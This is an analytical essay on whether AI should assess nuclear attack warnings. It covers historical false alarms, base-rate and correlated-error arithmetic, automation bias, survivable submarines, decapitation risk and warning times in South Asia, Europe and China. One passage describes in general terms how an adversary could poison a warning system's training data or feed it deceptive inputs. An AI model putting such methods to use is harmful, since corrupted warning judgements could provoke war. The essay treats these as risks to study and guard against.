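Software could have caught some of these false alarms faster than people did. Hart and Goldwater report that crews rejected the June 1980 warning because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and different command posts had different numbers. A simple program could check all three in a second. It could also have found that no sensor data supported the 1979 warning, and it could have matched the 1995 rocket to Norway's launch notice if someone had entered it. The 1983 alarm would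 have been harder to catch because the satellite data were wrong and the Soviet computers had already given them the highest confidence rating.

### Why most alarms would be false

A nuclear attack is so rare that even a very accurate detector would produce mostly false alarms. As a hypothetical example, suppose that one ambiguous event in 10 million is an attack, and that a detector recognises 99 percent of attacks and mistakes one harmless event in 10,000 for an attack. It would raise about 1,000 false alarms for every attack it detected.

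Out of 10 billion such events, 1,000 would be attacks, and the detector would catch 990 of them. It would also raise about a million false alarms. The chance that any given alarm is real would therefore be about one in 1,000. The same result comes from multiplying the odds:

odds of attack after the alarm = (1 ÷ 10,000,000) × (0.99 ÷ 0.0001) ≈ 1 in 1,000

Suppose a second sensor of a different kind also recognises 99 percent of attacks but errs only once in 1,000 harmless events. If its errors are independent of the detector's, it will confirm about 980 of the 990 real alarms and only about 1,000 of the million false ones. When both report an attack, the chance that it is real rises to about one half. This increase is the statistical case for dual phenomenology, but a president who launched whenever both sensors reported an attack would still be wrong about half the time.

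The improvement depends on the two sensors failing independently. A single model that reads both feeds could repeat its mistake about the satellite data when it interprets the radar data. The table changes how often this happens and keeps the other assumptions the same.

| Share of the first detector's false alarms that the second also reports | Chance of a real attack when both agree |
|---|---|
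| 1 in 1,000 (independent errors) | about 50 percent |
| 1 in 100 | about 9 percent |
| 1 in 10 | about 1 percent |
| all | about 0.1 percent |

If the model repeats every error, the second feed adds nothing and the chance returns to one in 1,000. If it repeats even one error in 100, most of the benefit is lost, although the crew would still see two confirmations on the screen.

Systems that run the same software can all fail at once. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future*, describe a 2007 flight in which eight F-22 fighters lost their navigation systems and some of their communications when they crossed the international date line, because all eight had the same software fault. After the second June 1980 alarm, NORAD switched to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software. Any AI that combines sensors would need similar separation, with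 one system assessing the satellite data, another assessing the radar data, and neither receiving the other's result.

The assumed odds of an attack matter as much as the error rates. At the 1979–80 rate of about 100 possibly threatening events a year, one attack in 10 million events would mean an attack every 100,000 years, which many people would consider far too optimistic. If attacks came every 1,000 years on average, two independent alarms would mean a 99 percent chance that an attack was real. The odds also rise in a crisis, and no sensor can measure by how much, so someone has to judge that, either in advance for the software or during a conference call at the time.

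Petrov's reasoning about the five missiles can also be put as odds. If, for example, only one real attack in 1,000 would begin with so few missiles, but half of all false alarms would show so few, then seeing five missiles cuts the odds of an attack by a factor of 500. A programmer could write this rule into the software, but it would be dangerous because a decapitation strike might also use only a few warheads.

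### Learning from attacks that never happened

The lack of real attacks to learn from matters most for software used to judge intent. Horowitz and his co-authors point out that a country preparing a surprise attack may look much like one preparing to retaliate because it fears an attack. People who write rules for the software do not know which signs would reliably distinguish the two. Horowitz and his co-authors conclude that machine learning could at best detect behaviour outside the norm.

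Simulations can only partly fill the gap. In November 1979 the simulated attack was realistic enough that operations staff could not immediately tell it was false, according to a declassified memo in the National Security Archive's collection. Software trained on simulated attacks would probably have been confident that the attack was real, since the data on the screen were exactly the kind it had learned to recognise. To catch the error, it would have needed to check whether any sensor had produced the data.

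New weapons make the shortage of training data worse. Decades of launch data cover many ICBMs and satellites but few long glides through the upper atmosphere and few fractional orbital flights. A neural network can give a wrong answer with high confidence when a case is unlike its training data. Designers can train the program to flag unfamiliar objects, but the crew would then have to judge the weapons that are supposed to make AI necessary.

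An adversary could also deliberately mislead the system. Horowitz and colleagues describe two methods. One is to feed a network data designed to make it misidentify its input with high confidence, and in 2019 they knew of no solution. The other is to corrupt the training data so that the system learns the wrong thing. An attacker would usually want an attack to look harmless, but a third country might want to provoke a war by making something harmless look like an attack.

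The crews rejected the false data in June 1980, but Hart and Goldwater asked whether they could have dealt with a real attack that followed a stream of such errors. The senators worried that an enemy could cause the errors deliberately, since repeated false alarms would teach crews to ignore the system. Software that raised alarms too readily could have the same effect unintentionally.

### When people defer to the screen

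The usual safeguard is to have a person review the machine's verdict, but automation bias weakens it. In a simulated flight task, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) asked participants to watch a set of gauges and respond when one needed attention. Some also had a computer aid that announced these events and recommended actions. The gauges were always right, while the aid was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to announce an event, the people using it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for people who faced the same events without an aid. People with the aid also followed wrong recommendations that the gauges contradicted.

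Participants in a simplified simulator may behave differently from trained crews, but soldiers have made similar mistakes in war. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, operators of the American Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. The operators decided whether to fire, but they trusted incorrect signals from their automated radars. Horowitz and colleagues cite Army researchers who found a culture of "trusting the system without question" among Patriot crews.

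A warning crew could also trust the software too little. In some experiments, people preferred human forecasters to an algorithm even after seeing the algorithm do better, and they lost confidence in it faster than in a human after a mistake. A crew might therefore rely too much on new software until its first public failure and then ignore it when it is right.

Bias can also enter through the data, before an operator sees any output. In the early 1980s the KGB, the Soviet security service, developed a computer program called VRYAN to track the balance of forces and tell leaders when they would need to strike first. Officers tended to submit information that matched their leaders' fears, so the program's results reinforced those fears. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that Soviet leaders may have found a numerical result more convincing because many of them had trained as engineers.

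Hart and Goldwater thought the system had worked in the June 1980 false alarm, because people had correctly judged the data and prevented any irrevocable step. Podvig stresses instead that people, following their checklists, continued the alert for half an hour after they had evidence that it was false. He finds no reasonable explanation for the threat assessment conference and doubts that a human in the loop guarantees much.

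Both readings fit the events, because they judge the crews by different standards. Nobody came close to launching a nuclear weapon that night, but the crews reacted to a column of random numbers even though they had direct sensor data. Podvig suggests imagining a sophisticated AI's assessment in place of those numbers. A call to NORAD might not settle the matter if nobody there understood how the software had produced the assessment. *Risks of AI-based early warning and decision-making systems in missile defence*, from the German research institute bidt, goes further, arguing that in the few minutes available, staff can only believe the machine's output.

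Podvig thinks the design of the command network, and the assumptions behind it, may matter more than whether its software is old or new, and he does not conclude that AI is especially dangerous. A force that expects an attack at any minute will write procedures that make crews act before they check. After June 1980, the Strategic Air Command changed one such procedure, without needing new technology, by telling its duty officer to compare NORAD's message with the direct sensor data, under most conditions, before alerting the bombers.

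### The case that software would cut false alarms

Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green describe many of these problems but still think that automation could make nuclear warning safer. Airliners and nuclear power plants have used automation to improve safety for decades. Early warning already relies on it, and Hart and Goldwater wrote in 1980 that the task would be impossible without computers. More sensors now produce more data, and crews who cannot keep up may miss evidence that an alarm is false.

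Supporters of AI in early warning argue that software that combines information quickly could give crews a fuller picture, which would help them recognise false signals as well as threats. A quicker, clearer assessment would leave leaders more time to weigh the evidence, and faster transmission of orders would let them wait longer before deciding. They also argue that software could search large amounts of intelligence for unusual military activity. If it found none, leaders might be less afraid of a surprise attack and less tempted to strike first.

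They also propose a way to reduce automation bias. In 1983 the Soviet system displayed the words "launch" and "missile strike" to Petrov, although it had measured only a flash. A system that reported only the flash would leave the interpretation to the operator and keep the uncertainty visible. Interpretation takes time, so this form of automation could lower the risk of error but give up some of the speed that Lowther and McGiffin want.

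The argument recurs in later scholarship. Schwartz and Horowitz summarise the view, which they also attribute to Cox and Williams (2021), that effective systems could warn leaders earlier and more accurately, giving them more time to think carefully.

Past false alarms support part of this case. Software can check whether a warning has real sensor data behind it, or whether someone announced a rocket launch in advance. These checks address known mistakes and need no examples of nuclear war. Their errors would also be easier to find, because a person can look at the same data and launch notice.

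The case is weaker for software that decides whether an attack is happening. In a 2019 paper, Horowitz and colleagues judged machine learning too immature to work without human control on high-risk tasks such as nuclear operations, and called many of the possible improvements to command systems speculative. AI has advanced enormously since then, so their view of its maturity is out of date. But there are still just as few real attacks to learn from, and greater capability does not by itself make two sensors' errors independent.

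Reducing false alarms can also mean missing more attacks. In the assumed example, a stricter setting might raise a false alarm only once in 100,000 harmless events but catch only 90 percent of attacks. The chance that an alarm was real would rise from about one in 1,000 to about one in 110, but the system would miss ten times as many attacks. Horowitz and colleagues expect countries that are confident they could retaliate to accept more missed warnings, because a missed warning would be less damaging to them.

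### What tests would have to show

Supporters could test much of their claim in peacetime. The government could run the software on recorded data from past false alarms, missile tests and satellite launches that were not used in training, and count its errors. It could also leave one type of missile out of the training data and check whether the software flags that type as unfamiliar. Testers could insert faults into the satellite feed and check whether the radar verdict changes too, and a separate team could try to deceive the system.

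If a system handles a series of independent harmless events without a false alarm, we can be 95 percent confident that its error rate is below about three divided by the number of events. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 such events. At the 1979–80 rate of about 2,600 conferences a year, collecting that many would take almost 12 years. If the United States has kept usable recordings since then, it may already have enough.

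No such test could measure how often both sensors would be wrong at once. With the assumed error rates, an independent pair would falsely agree once in 10 million harmless events, and confirming that rate would take about 30 million such events. Engineers would have to argue from the design that the two systems cannot share a fault, and the 1980 chip shows how hard it is to anticipate every fault. Harold Brown, the defense secretary, told Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the suspected chip fail again in tests. Podvig adds that a chip inserting twos does not explain why a screen showed 9,000 missiles during a brief earlier incident on 28 May.

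The software would also have to improve people's decisions. Crews could work through the same scenarios with and without it, including some in which it was wrong, as Skitka and her colleagues did with their flight simulator. The useful measures would be how often crews using the software dismiss false alarms and recognise attacks, and how many minutes they take.

As of October 2026, no public trial for nuclear warning appears to meet these standards. NORAD's demonstrations of its Pathfinder software come closest, but they did not involve missiles. The military may have classified results, and it could reasonably keep secret any details that would help an enemy deceive the system, but it need not hide the number of errors. Hart and Goldwater published yearly counts of warning conferences in 1980, at a tense point in the Cold War, along with the cause of each of the four most serious alerts.

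## Whether survivable forces remove the need to launch fast

Even after good tests, nobody could be sure how often two warning systems would be wrong at the same moment. A president who can wait does not need to know, because within about half an hour it will be clear whether warheads have landed. Critics of the argument for speed start from this point and hold that the certainty of retaliation deters an enemy, so it matters little whether retaliation comes in twenty minutes or the next day. A country with submarines hidden at sea can therefore ride out an attack, and it loses little if new weapons shorten its warning.

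### What would survive a surprise

*United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the United States had about 3,700 warheads in its stockpile in February 2026, of which about 1,770 were deployed. The 2024 edition gave the same deployed total and divided it by type of force. About 100 of the deployed weapons are tactical bombs in Europe, and the rest are as follows.

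| Force | Deployed warheads | After a surprise attack in peacetime |
|---|---|---|
| Submarine missiles | about 970 | Warheads at sea survive |
| Silo missiles | 400 | Most are lost unless they launch first |
| Bomber bases in the United States | about 300 | Most are lost unless crews load the aircraft and take off |

The Navy has 14 missile submarines, which carry an average of about 90 warheads each, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Not all are at sea at once. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *United States of America*, whose data may be a few years old, reports that four or five are on constant "hard alert", in position and ready to fire. Those submarines alone would carry 360 to 450 warheads, most with a yield of at least 90 kilotons, about six times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Any others at sea would survive too, though some might need time to come within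 range.

These numbers could change quickly. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026. In *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits*, Knox (2026) expected that without the treaty each country could add hundreds of warheads within weeks and double its deployed force within a few years. More warheads on American submarines would mean more survive an attack, but more Russian warheads would make it easier for Russia to attack the silos and still have plenty left.

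### Who would give up launch on warning

Several people who once ran parts of this system have wanted the United States to stop planning to launch on warning. William Perry, defense secretary under President Clinton, argued for this in *The Button* (2020), written with the arms control analyst Tom Collina. James Cartwright, a retired general who had headed Strategic Command, argued for it in 2015 with Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian general. Blair campaigned for the change through much of his career, and William Odom wanted to cancel the option in 1979.

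Winnefeld does not go that far, although people who do often find his proposal for a delayed and cancellable response useful. He would let a president who was certain of an attack launch at once. He would also keep the silo missiles, because they can launch sooner than anything else and would be a backup if a technical fault disabled the submarines' missiles or warheads. Chambers and colleagues also want to keep the option to launch at once.

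### The missiles in the silos

The most obvious objection to waiting is that the silo missiles would be lost. They carry about a quarter of the deployed long-range warheads, but they would make up a larger share of the usable force in a peacetime surprise attack, when most bombers and some submarines would be caught at their bases. The 400 silo warheads would then roughly equal the number on submarines ready to fire, so waiting could halve the immediate response.

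Several hundred surviving warheads are enough, by almost any standard, to make an attack plainly not worth it. They may not be enough if the president also wants to destroy a long list of military targets.

The Heritage Foundation's *America's Strategic Deterrent* defends silo missiles on grounds that hold even if they never launch on warning. Because the silos are hardened, an enemy has to aim more than one powerful warhead at each, so a disarming strike would have to be very large and would provoke the American response that the enemy was trying to avoid. At two warheads per silo, the 400 missiles would absorb 800 warheads, about half of the 1,550 that New START allowed each side. The attacker would have to use that many whether or not the missiles had already left their silos. Launching on warning adds the risk that the warheads hit empty silos, which strengthens deterrence, but only slightly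 if the submarines have already made the attack pointless.

The new weapons do leave less time to launch before impact. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, calculate that a president must decide at least nine minutes before impact if all the silo missiles are to escape. Blair's timeline puts this deadline at 13 minutes, which includes a margin of about three minutes after the last missile leaves. The nine-minute limit gives the president 14 minutes to decide after radar confirms an attack by ordinary ICBM warheads, but only two for a glide vehicle. The two-minute figure is for the route that suits the defender best, from the Russian base at Dombarovsky almost directly over the American radar at Thule in Greenland to the silos around Minot, North Dakota.

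Fetter and Sankaran are not very worried about this. Russia would need hundreds of long-range gliders to threaten most of the silos. If it built them, they suggest, the United States could accept confirmation from two sets of infrared satellites, one that detects the launch and another that tracks the hot glider. Either way, the risk is losing the option to launch one part of the arsenal before it is hit.

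### Limiting the damage

A president might also want to launch quickly to destroy weapons that the enemy has not yet fired. This is the best argument for launching quickly that does not depend on fear of losing the silo missiles, since every enemy warhead destroyed on the ground might save a city.

Launching fast gains less time than it seems to. In Blair's timeline, the silo missiles launch between minutes 22 and 27 and land about half an hour later, at minutes 52 to 57. His submarines fire 18 to 23 minutes after the president's decision. If the president decided as soon as the first warhead detonated at minute 30, the submarines would fire at about minutes 48 to 53. Fetter and Sankaran give long-range missiles a flight time of 20 to 40 minutes, so the submarines' warheads would land between minutes 68 and 93. Waiting would therefore delay retaliation by roughly 15 to 35 minutes, plus however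 long the president took to decide.

The enemy could fire its remaining missiles in either interval. Russia has its own warning satellites and radars and would detect the American launch within about a minute. In December 2022 Vladimir Putin said that when his system signals an attack, "we launch hundreds of missiles that are impossible to stop". An American salvo aimed at missiles still in their silos could prompt Russia to launch them.

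Missiles on trucks would be harder to destroy, however fast the retaliation. Fetter and Sankaran cite estimates that an attacker would need several to a dozen nuclear warheads for each launcher confined to a single road, and several dozen for each one that can choose among roads or drive off them. Submarines at sea would be out of reach. Fast retaliation could therefore limit damage mainly by hitting submarines in port, bombers on the ground and any silo missiles the enemy had held back.

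Fetter and Sankaran use estimates that an attack on the American silos with today's warheads might kill one to seven million people, mostly through fallout, and an American launch would not save them. If the alarm were false, a launch meant to limit damage would cause all the damage.

### If submarines became easier to find

The rebuttal depends on submarines staying hidden. Fetter and Sankaran examine the quantum sensors that some analysts expect to expose them. A steel hull distorts the Earth's magnetic field, but the distortion weakens with the cube of the distance, so a sensor a thousand times more sensitive detects it only ten times farther away. Ordinary magnetometers can detect a well-protected missile submarine at a few hundred metres. A superconducting magnetometer might detect it at a few kilometres, and a device at the theoretical limit perhaps at ten.

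American submarines can patrol almost 300 million square kilometres of ocean and still reach targets in Russia. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that an enemy with reliable sensors that worked at five kilometres would need millions of floating platforms to watch that area continuously. Sweeping it once a day would take about 10,000 flying drones or 100,000 underwater ones, always in operation. They compare these figures with the number of airliners in flight and commercial ships at sea at any moment.

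Even a daily sweep would leave the enemy with positions up to a day old. A submarine moving at five knots covers about 220 km in that time. The navy under threat could also release hundreds or thousands of cheap magnetic decoys for each submarine. The sensors would work better in a narrow strait, or for following a submarine already found.

Satellite radar might detect a shallow, fast submarine from the 10 to 20 centimetre waves it raises at the surface, if operators already knew where to point the satellite. A submarine travelling at five knots at a depth of 100 metres raises no detectable waves.

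AI could make submarines easier to find mainly by improving sonar. In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) reviewed quantum sensors, AI, satellites and advanced acoustics. He found that only AI processing of passive sonar, which listens without sending out a pulse, brings a real, though incremental, improvement in detection. He thinks none of these technologies meaningfully threatens today's survivable submarine forces in the near term. Stefanick (2025) goes further and expects the protection of missile submarines to improve faster than the threats to them, partly because a navy can use the same new technologies to guard its own boats. He thinks submarines will probably remain reliable for retaliation for 20 years and beyond.

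Other authors are less confident. *Fluid Foundations* warns that advances in marine sensing, increasingly driven by civilian aims such as studying the climate, could make the oceans more transparent than ever. *Transparent Oceans?* (2020) concludes that hiding missile submarines may be impossible by the 2050s. DW has reported that a Chinese team aims to build a self-learning network that can scan the ocean in real time, but it is not yet a working system. Much of the disagreement comes from the different periods they consider. Sanchez is writing about the near term, but submarines that enter service in the 2030s will still be at sea in the 2050s.

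The boldest forecast is in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, where the blogger pimpale argues that by the mid-2030s AI could make research and production so cheap that the United States or China could field the sensors, accurate missiles and interceptors needed for a disarming strike, perhaps two to five years after gaining a large enough lead in AI. The attacker would strike without warning in peacetime, when only a handful of the target's submarines are hidden at sea, and use missile defences to intercept whatever the surviving forces launch.

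The argument is speculative, and by its own figures the scenario is far off. It would require thousands of new ground-based interceptors and about 100,000 in orbit. The United States now has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, and pimpale gives each a 55 percent chance of a hit. The blogger also accepts that the need for experiments would eventually limit how much AI can speed up research, and that a country can usually preserve its ability to retaliate more easily than an enemy can build a defence against it.

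An attacker would also need to be almost certain of finding every submarine, because even one carries about 90 warheads. Recognition software is not yet reliable enough for that. Fetter and Sankaran describe an experimental US Air Force program that was right about 25 percent of the time after testers changed the sensor's viewing angle, though it estimated its own success rate at 90 percent.

If submarines became easy to track, the case for launching fast would be much stronger, because the United States would again depend on missiles and bombers that it had to launch or lose. It would probably have years to notice the change, since nobody could build 100,000 underwater drones in secret. It could also respond in other ways, such as using decoys, quieter submarines and escorts.

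### A force that nobody can order to fire

Finding the weapons is only one way to prevent retaliation. An interview by the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez lists two others: building strong missile defences and disabling the networks that carry launch orders. Even a well-hidden submarine will not fire if its crew receives no order.

In the 1990s, according to Fetter and Sankaran, the Pentagon discovered an electronic back door that outsiders could have used to send launch orders to its missile submarines. It has since found serious cyber vulnerabilities in newer weapons, including the Columbia-class submarines planned to replace today's fleet. A cyberattack that shut down the command network could in theory make the whole arsenal unusable. But Russia's experience in Ukraine suggests that such attacks are hard to repeat. Its hack of a satellite network just before the 2022 invasion disabled users'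 modems, yet Ukrainian forces kept fighting, and none of the hundred or more later attacks on satellite systems was as sophisticated.

Replacing a dead president is harder than replacing damaged links, which is mostly an engineering problem, so decapitation is the most serious objection to waiting. Wright and Fetter find it "extremely difficult" to imagine an attack that destroyed a large part of the American arsenal, with its hundreds of silos, dispersible bombers and hidden submarines. But they list only five important command targets: the White House, the Pentagon, Joint Base Andrews, Offutt and Raven Rock, a bunker complex about 100 km from Washington. One or two space rockets could carry enough warheads to cover them all.

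More submarines would not help against such an attack. Faster assessment would not help much either, because a weapon disguised as a satellite might leave only three to nine minutes between the first sign of attack and impact. A Russian submarine near the American coast could also leave very little time, although coming so close would expose it to US anti-submarine forces.

Still, the attacker could not be sure of success. Wright and Fetter think that hitting the other command sites, at Tinker Air Force Base in Oklahoma and around Colorado Springs, would probably take separate rockets. Tinker is the home of the Navy's airborne command post, so the smallest version of the attack would leave at least one means of relaying an order. A warhead steering sideways out of orbit might not be accurate enough to destroy Raven Rock, which is deeply buried. The attacker could more plausibly kill everyone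 with the authority to give the order. Wright and Fetter think an adversary could reasonably believe that killing the president and most successors would prevent, reduce or at least greatly delay retaliation.

Lowther and McGiffin would solve this by having software give the order. Winnefeld's delayed response solves part of it by letting the president give the order without being sure that the attack was real. But giving the order would still take a few minutes, and a disguised attack might not leave that much time.

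### Remedies that need no faster assessment

Several other measures would reduce the danger without relying on software to judge an attack. Wright and Fetter propose some of them.

| Measure | Who suggests it | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a presidential successor somewhere safe during a crisis | Wright and Fetter | An adversary may take it as preparation for war; no help against a surprise in peacetime |
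| Brief the successor on options agreed in advance | Wright and Fetter | The options may not fit the attack |
| Order a delayed response that the president can cancel | Winnefeld | Needs a few minutes' warning and working links |
| Keep command aircraft in the air | US practice until 1990 | Aircraft, crews and fuel; protects officers, not the president |
| Send orders through hundreds of small satellites | Fetter and Sankaran | Submerged submarines cannot receive the signals |
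| Require strict notice of satellite launches in a crisis | Wright and Fetter | Slows the replacement of lost satellites; notices often change |
| Ban tests of warheads on fractional orbital paths | Wright and Fetter | Needs Russian and Chinese agreement; a desperate government might use an untested weapon |

Protecting a successor does the most to address the decapitation problem, and it is also among the cheapest measures. The United States reportedly does something similar during the president's annual State of the Union address, when most of the government's leaders are in one room. To deter an attack, Washington would have to let rivals know that the arrangement exists but hide where the successor is. A successor who has never practised the procedure, or whose authority officers doubt, would deter less.

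Timing is the main weakness. Wright and Fetter expect an adversary to consider decapitation only in a desperate crisis, when the successor would already have moved. If they are wrong and the attack comes outside a crisis, the successor may be in Washington with the other leaders. The United States could close this gap by always keeping one senior official in the line of succession away from the capital. This would inconvenience the official but cost little compared with the at least $516 billion that the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Nuclear Modernization Programs* gives for buying new missiles, bombers and submarines.

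Satellites in low orbit could make the links more resilient at moderate cost. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that a Starlink communication satellite costs about $250,000 and that launch costs as little as $1,500 a kilogram. At those prices, a thousand satellites of 260 kg would cost about $640 million to build and launch. Jam-resistant military versions would cost considerably more. With 30,000 satellites in orbit, about two dozen would be above the horizon from any point on Earth, and an enemy would have to destroy satellites faster than the United States could replace them. Submarines would need an antenna at or near the surface to use the satellites, so they could supplement the Navy's low-frequency radio but not replace it.

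The agreements are less dependable. A test ban would leave an attacker less sure of its warheads, but Wright and Fetter themselves say it might not be decisive in a crisis. If the ban also covered depressed trajectories, it would restrict the United States. In March 2005, the United States flew a Trident submarine missile 2,200 km on such a trajectory in 11 or 12 minutes, as part of a plan to fit conventional warheads.

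### How much the rebuttal settles

For the United States, survivable forces remove the need to launch before the warheads land. Its submarines at sea could inflict enormous damage hours or days later, and the best recent work gives no reason to expect them to become easy to find soon. The last of the four premises behind Lowther and McGiffin's argument is that nothing else protects retaliation as well, and this is wrong as far as the weapons are concerned. Shorter warning does take away the chance to save the silo missiles, and some chance of hitting enemy weapons still on the ground.

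The concern about shorter warning times is stronger when applied to the people who give the launch order. Faster assessment would help a little by giving the president a few more minutes to escape, provided crews recognise the launch. It would help more to have a successor outside Washington whose authority officers accept and whose options are already prepared, and this would still work if every warning system failed. It is not public whether the United States has such an arrangement at times other than the State of the Union address.

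A president can also feel rushed despite the rebuttal. As long as launch on warning remains an option, officers will tell the president how many minutes are left to use it, and new weapons will reduce that number. The government could end the pressure by giving up the option, or ease it by adopting Winnefeld's delayed order and training presidents to use it. Both are policy decisions that do not require better software.

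## Countries with shorter distances or smaller arsenals

The United States can wait before responding to a warning because Russian ICBMs need about half an hour to reach it and several of its missile submarines are always hidden at sea. Other nuclear states lack one or both of these advantages. India and Pakistan are neighbours, and Russia's shorter-range missiles can reach most of Europe. China has about a sixth as many warheads as the United States, and Russia keeps about half of its deployed long-range warheads on land.

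### Seven minutes from Islamabad to New Delhi

The claim that a missile would take about six minutes to fly between Islamabad and New Delhi is easy to check. The cities are about 690 km apart, and over so short a distance the Earth is nearly flat. A missile on a minimum-energy trajectory then coasts for:

time = √(2 × distance ÷ g)

That comes to 6.3 minutes. The curve of the Earth adds a little, and getting up to speed adds about half a minute, so the whole flight takes about seven minutes.

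A longer-range missile fired low would arrive sooner. If it left at 3 km a second and 24 degrees above the horizontal, instead of 2.6 km a second and 45 degrees, it would climb to only about 80 km and reach its target in about five minutes. Any ballistic missile with a range of about 900 km can reach 3 km a second.

In Wright and Tracy's models, a hypersonic glide vehicle covers 660 km in 5.1 minutes and a hypersonic cruise missile takes 6.6 minutes. The glide vehicle arrives about two minutes sooner than a ballistic missile on an ordinary trajectory, but no sooner than one on a low trajectory.

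The main difficulty is the short time left after a ballistic missile is detected. By the radar horizon formula used above for cruise missiles, a powerful radar near New Delhi could detect a missile from Islamabad once it had climbed to about 28 km, roughly a minute after launch and six minutes before impact. In Blair's timeline the president's briefing ends at minute 10, three minutes after the missile would have landed. Instant analysis of the sensor data would move the end of the briefing to minute 7, about the moment of impact, so software that only assesses the attack could not make launching on warning possible between the two capitals. Software that also ordered the launch might, but it would probably have to act on radar alone, because neither country is known to have satellites that detect missile launches.

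Two recent events show how little time there is. In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed BrahMos cruise missile, which flew more than 100 km into Pakistan and crashed. India blamed a technical malfunction, and Pakistan did not retaliate. During the fighting of May 2025, India fired BrahMos missiles at Pakistani air bases. Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, later said that Pakistan had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether one of them carried a nuclear warhead. He is a politician describing an enemy's attack, so he may have exaggerated how short the time was, but the uncertainty about the warhead was real.

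India has declared that it will not use nuclear weapons first, which commits it to absorbing a strike, and it has a few missile submarines. Pakistan relies mainly on aircraft and truck-mounted missiles, so it has more reason than India to fear losing its weapons early in a war. Indian officials say little about AI and nuclear weapons. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, found signs that AI is used to manufacture Indian missiles but no detailed commitments on nuclear use. Retired military experts, rather than officials, called for human oversight.

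### Europe and the submarines of Britain and France

Hypersonic weapons look more dramatic in Europe because writers often compare them with slow cruise missiles. *Hypersonic Weapons: Tactical Uses and Strategic Goals* (Cummings, 2019), a paper from the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, describes a hypothetical Russian attack on Sofia from the Gulf of Finland, 1,200 miles (about 1,930 km) away. A subsonic Kalibr cruise missile would take about two hours, while Kinzhal, an air-launched Russian missile, would take 11 minutes at Mach 10. Kinzhal could reach London, Paris or Rome from Russia's western border in the same time.

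An ordinary ballistic missile would cover the same distance in about 12 minutes, so the hypersonic missile arrives one minute sooner. Even that difference depends on Kinzhal staying at Mach 10 all the way, whereas a glider slows down. Most analysts class Kinzhal as a ballistic missile fired from an aircraft, although Cummings calls it a glide vehicle.

| Route | Ballistic missile on its usual path | Ballistic missile on a lower path | Hypersonic weapon |
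|---|---|---|---|
| Islamabad to New Delhi, about 690 km | about 7 minutes | about 5 minutes | 5 to 7 minutes |
| Western Russia to London or Paris, about 1,900 km | about 12 minutes | more than 9 minutes | about 11 minutes |
| Western Russia to Washington, about 7,500 km | about 30 minutes | about 21 minutes | about 25 minutes |

The lower path in the second row is the CIA's estimate for a Soviet submarine missile flying 1,850 km. Moving the target from Washington to London cuts an ordinary missile's flight by 18 minutes, far more than any change of weapon does.

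Europe had more warning time between 1991, when the superpowers finished destroying their intermediate-range missiles, and 2019, when the treaty banning them collapsed. A warning of about ten minutes for missiles launched from Russian territory is new compared with 2000, but Europe already faced warnings that short in 1983.

Cummings makes a better point about fixed reaction times. If a defender needs five minutes to respond, an attacker has to launch a subsonic missile from within about 60 miles to beat the response, but can launch a Mach 10 missile from about 570 miles away. Cummings expects this to increase interest in interceptors that fire without human approval and to make striking first more attractive. Both concerns are mainly about defending bases and cities, and neither requires software to decide on nuclear retaliation.

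In 2024, the same year he and McGiffin published their second article calling for an American dead hand, Adam Lowther endorsed the critics' answer on retaliation. In *The Evolving Context for Deterrence*, Cimbala and Lowther (2024) point out that Europe is especially exposed because Russian bases are close, and write that the "only viable option may be" a secure second-strike force that can ride out an attack, find out whether it was nuclear and respond accordingly.

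Britain already relies entirely on submarines for its nuclear deterrent. It has four, armed with Trident missiles, and has kept a missile submarine on patrol continuously since 1969. Each submarine carries a sealed letter in which the prime minister tells the commander what to do if an attack has destroyed the British government. Britain therefore doesn't need a warning system, a successor or software to be able to respond to a decapitation strike. France also keeps at least one of its four missile submarines at sea, and has nuclear missiles that its aircraft can launch.

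Cimbala and Lowther worry that a British or French leader might feel pressed to use nuclear weapons before losing them. This worry applies much more to aircraft on their bases, including those that would carry NATO's American bombs, than to a submarine on patrol. Even for the aircraft, Cimbala and Lowther think a pre-emptive NATO nuclear strike is highly unlikely, because the allies would have to decide together.

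The weakness of the European arrangement is that so much depends on one boat. If an enemy had a one in ten chance of finding any given submarine on the day of an attack, and each search succeeded or failed independently, it would have a one in ten chance of catching the only British boat on patrol but only a one in 100,000 chance of catching five American boats. A breakthrough in sensors that exposed all submarines at once would remove most of the American advantage. Until then, Britain and France have a stronger case for quieter boats and better escorts than for faster warning. Both countries adopted versions of the American pledge on human control of nuclear use in 2022, according to Pranay Vaddi on ChinaTalk.

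### China's new silos

China long responded to the threat of a first strike by keeping a modest force that could retaliate afterward. *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* (Zhao, 2024) traces this approach to the first leaders of the People's Republic and describes growing Chinese interest in launching under attack.

The new silos help explain that interest. China has built about 320 in its northern deserts and another 30 at older missile fields. Arms Control Today, the Arms Control Association's journal, reported in early 2026 that, according to the Pentagon, about 100 of the new silos held DF-31 missiles. These missiles use solid fuel, so crews do not need to fuel them before launch. The Pentagon also described Chinese progress towards "early warning counterstrike", its term for launching after a warning but before the enemy's warheads land.

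A silo cannot move, which gives its owner a reason to launch the missile inside before the silo is hit. An attacker who aimed two warheads at each of China's 350 new silos would need 700, a large share of the roughly 1,770 that the United States has deployed. Because the attacker might not know which silos are empty, it would probably have to aim at all of them. The silos therefore protect China to some extent even if it never launches on warning. But a missile from an American submarine 3,000 to 4,000 km away in the western Pacific could reach the silo fields in north-western China in roughly 15 to 19 minutes. A Chinese leader who wanted to launch before the silos were hit would therefore have less time than an American president facing Russian ICBMs.

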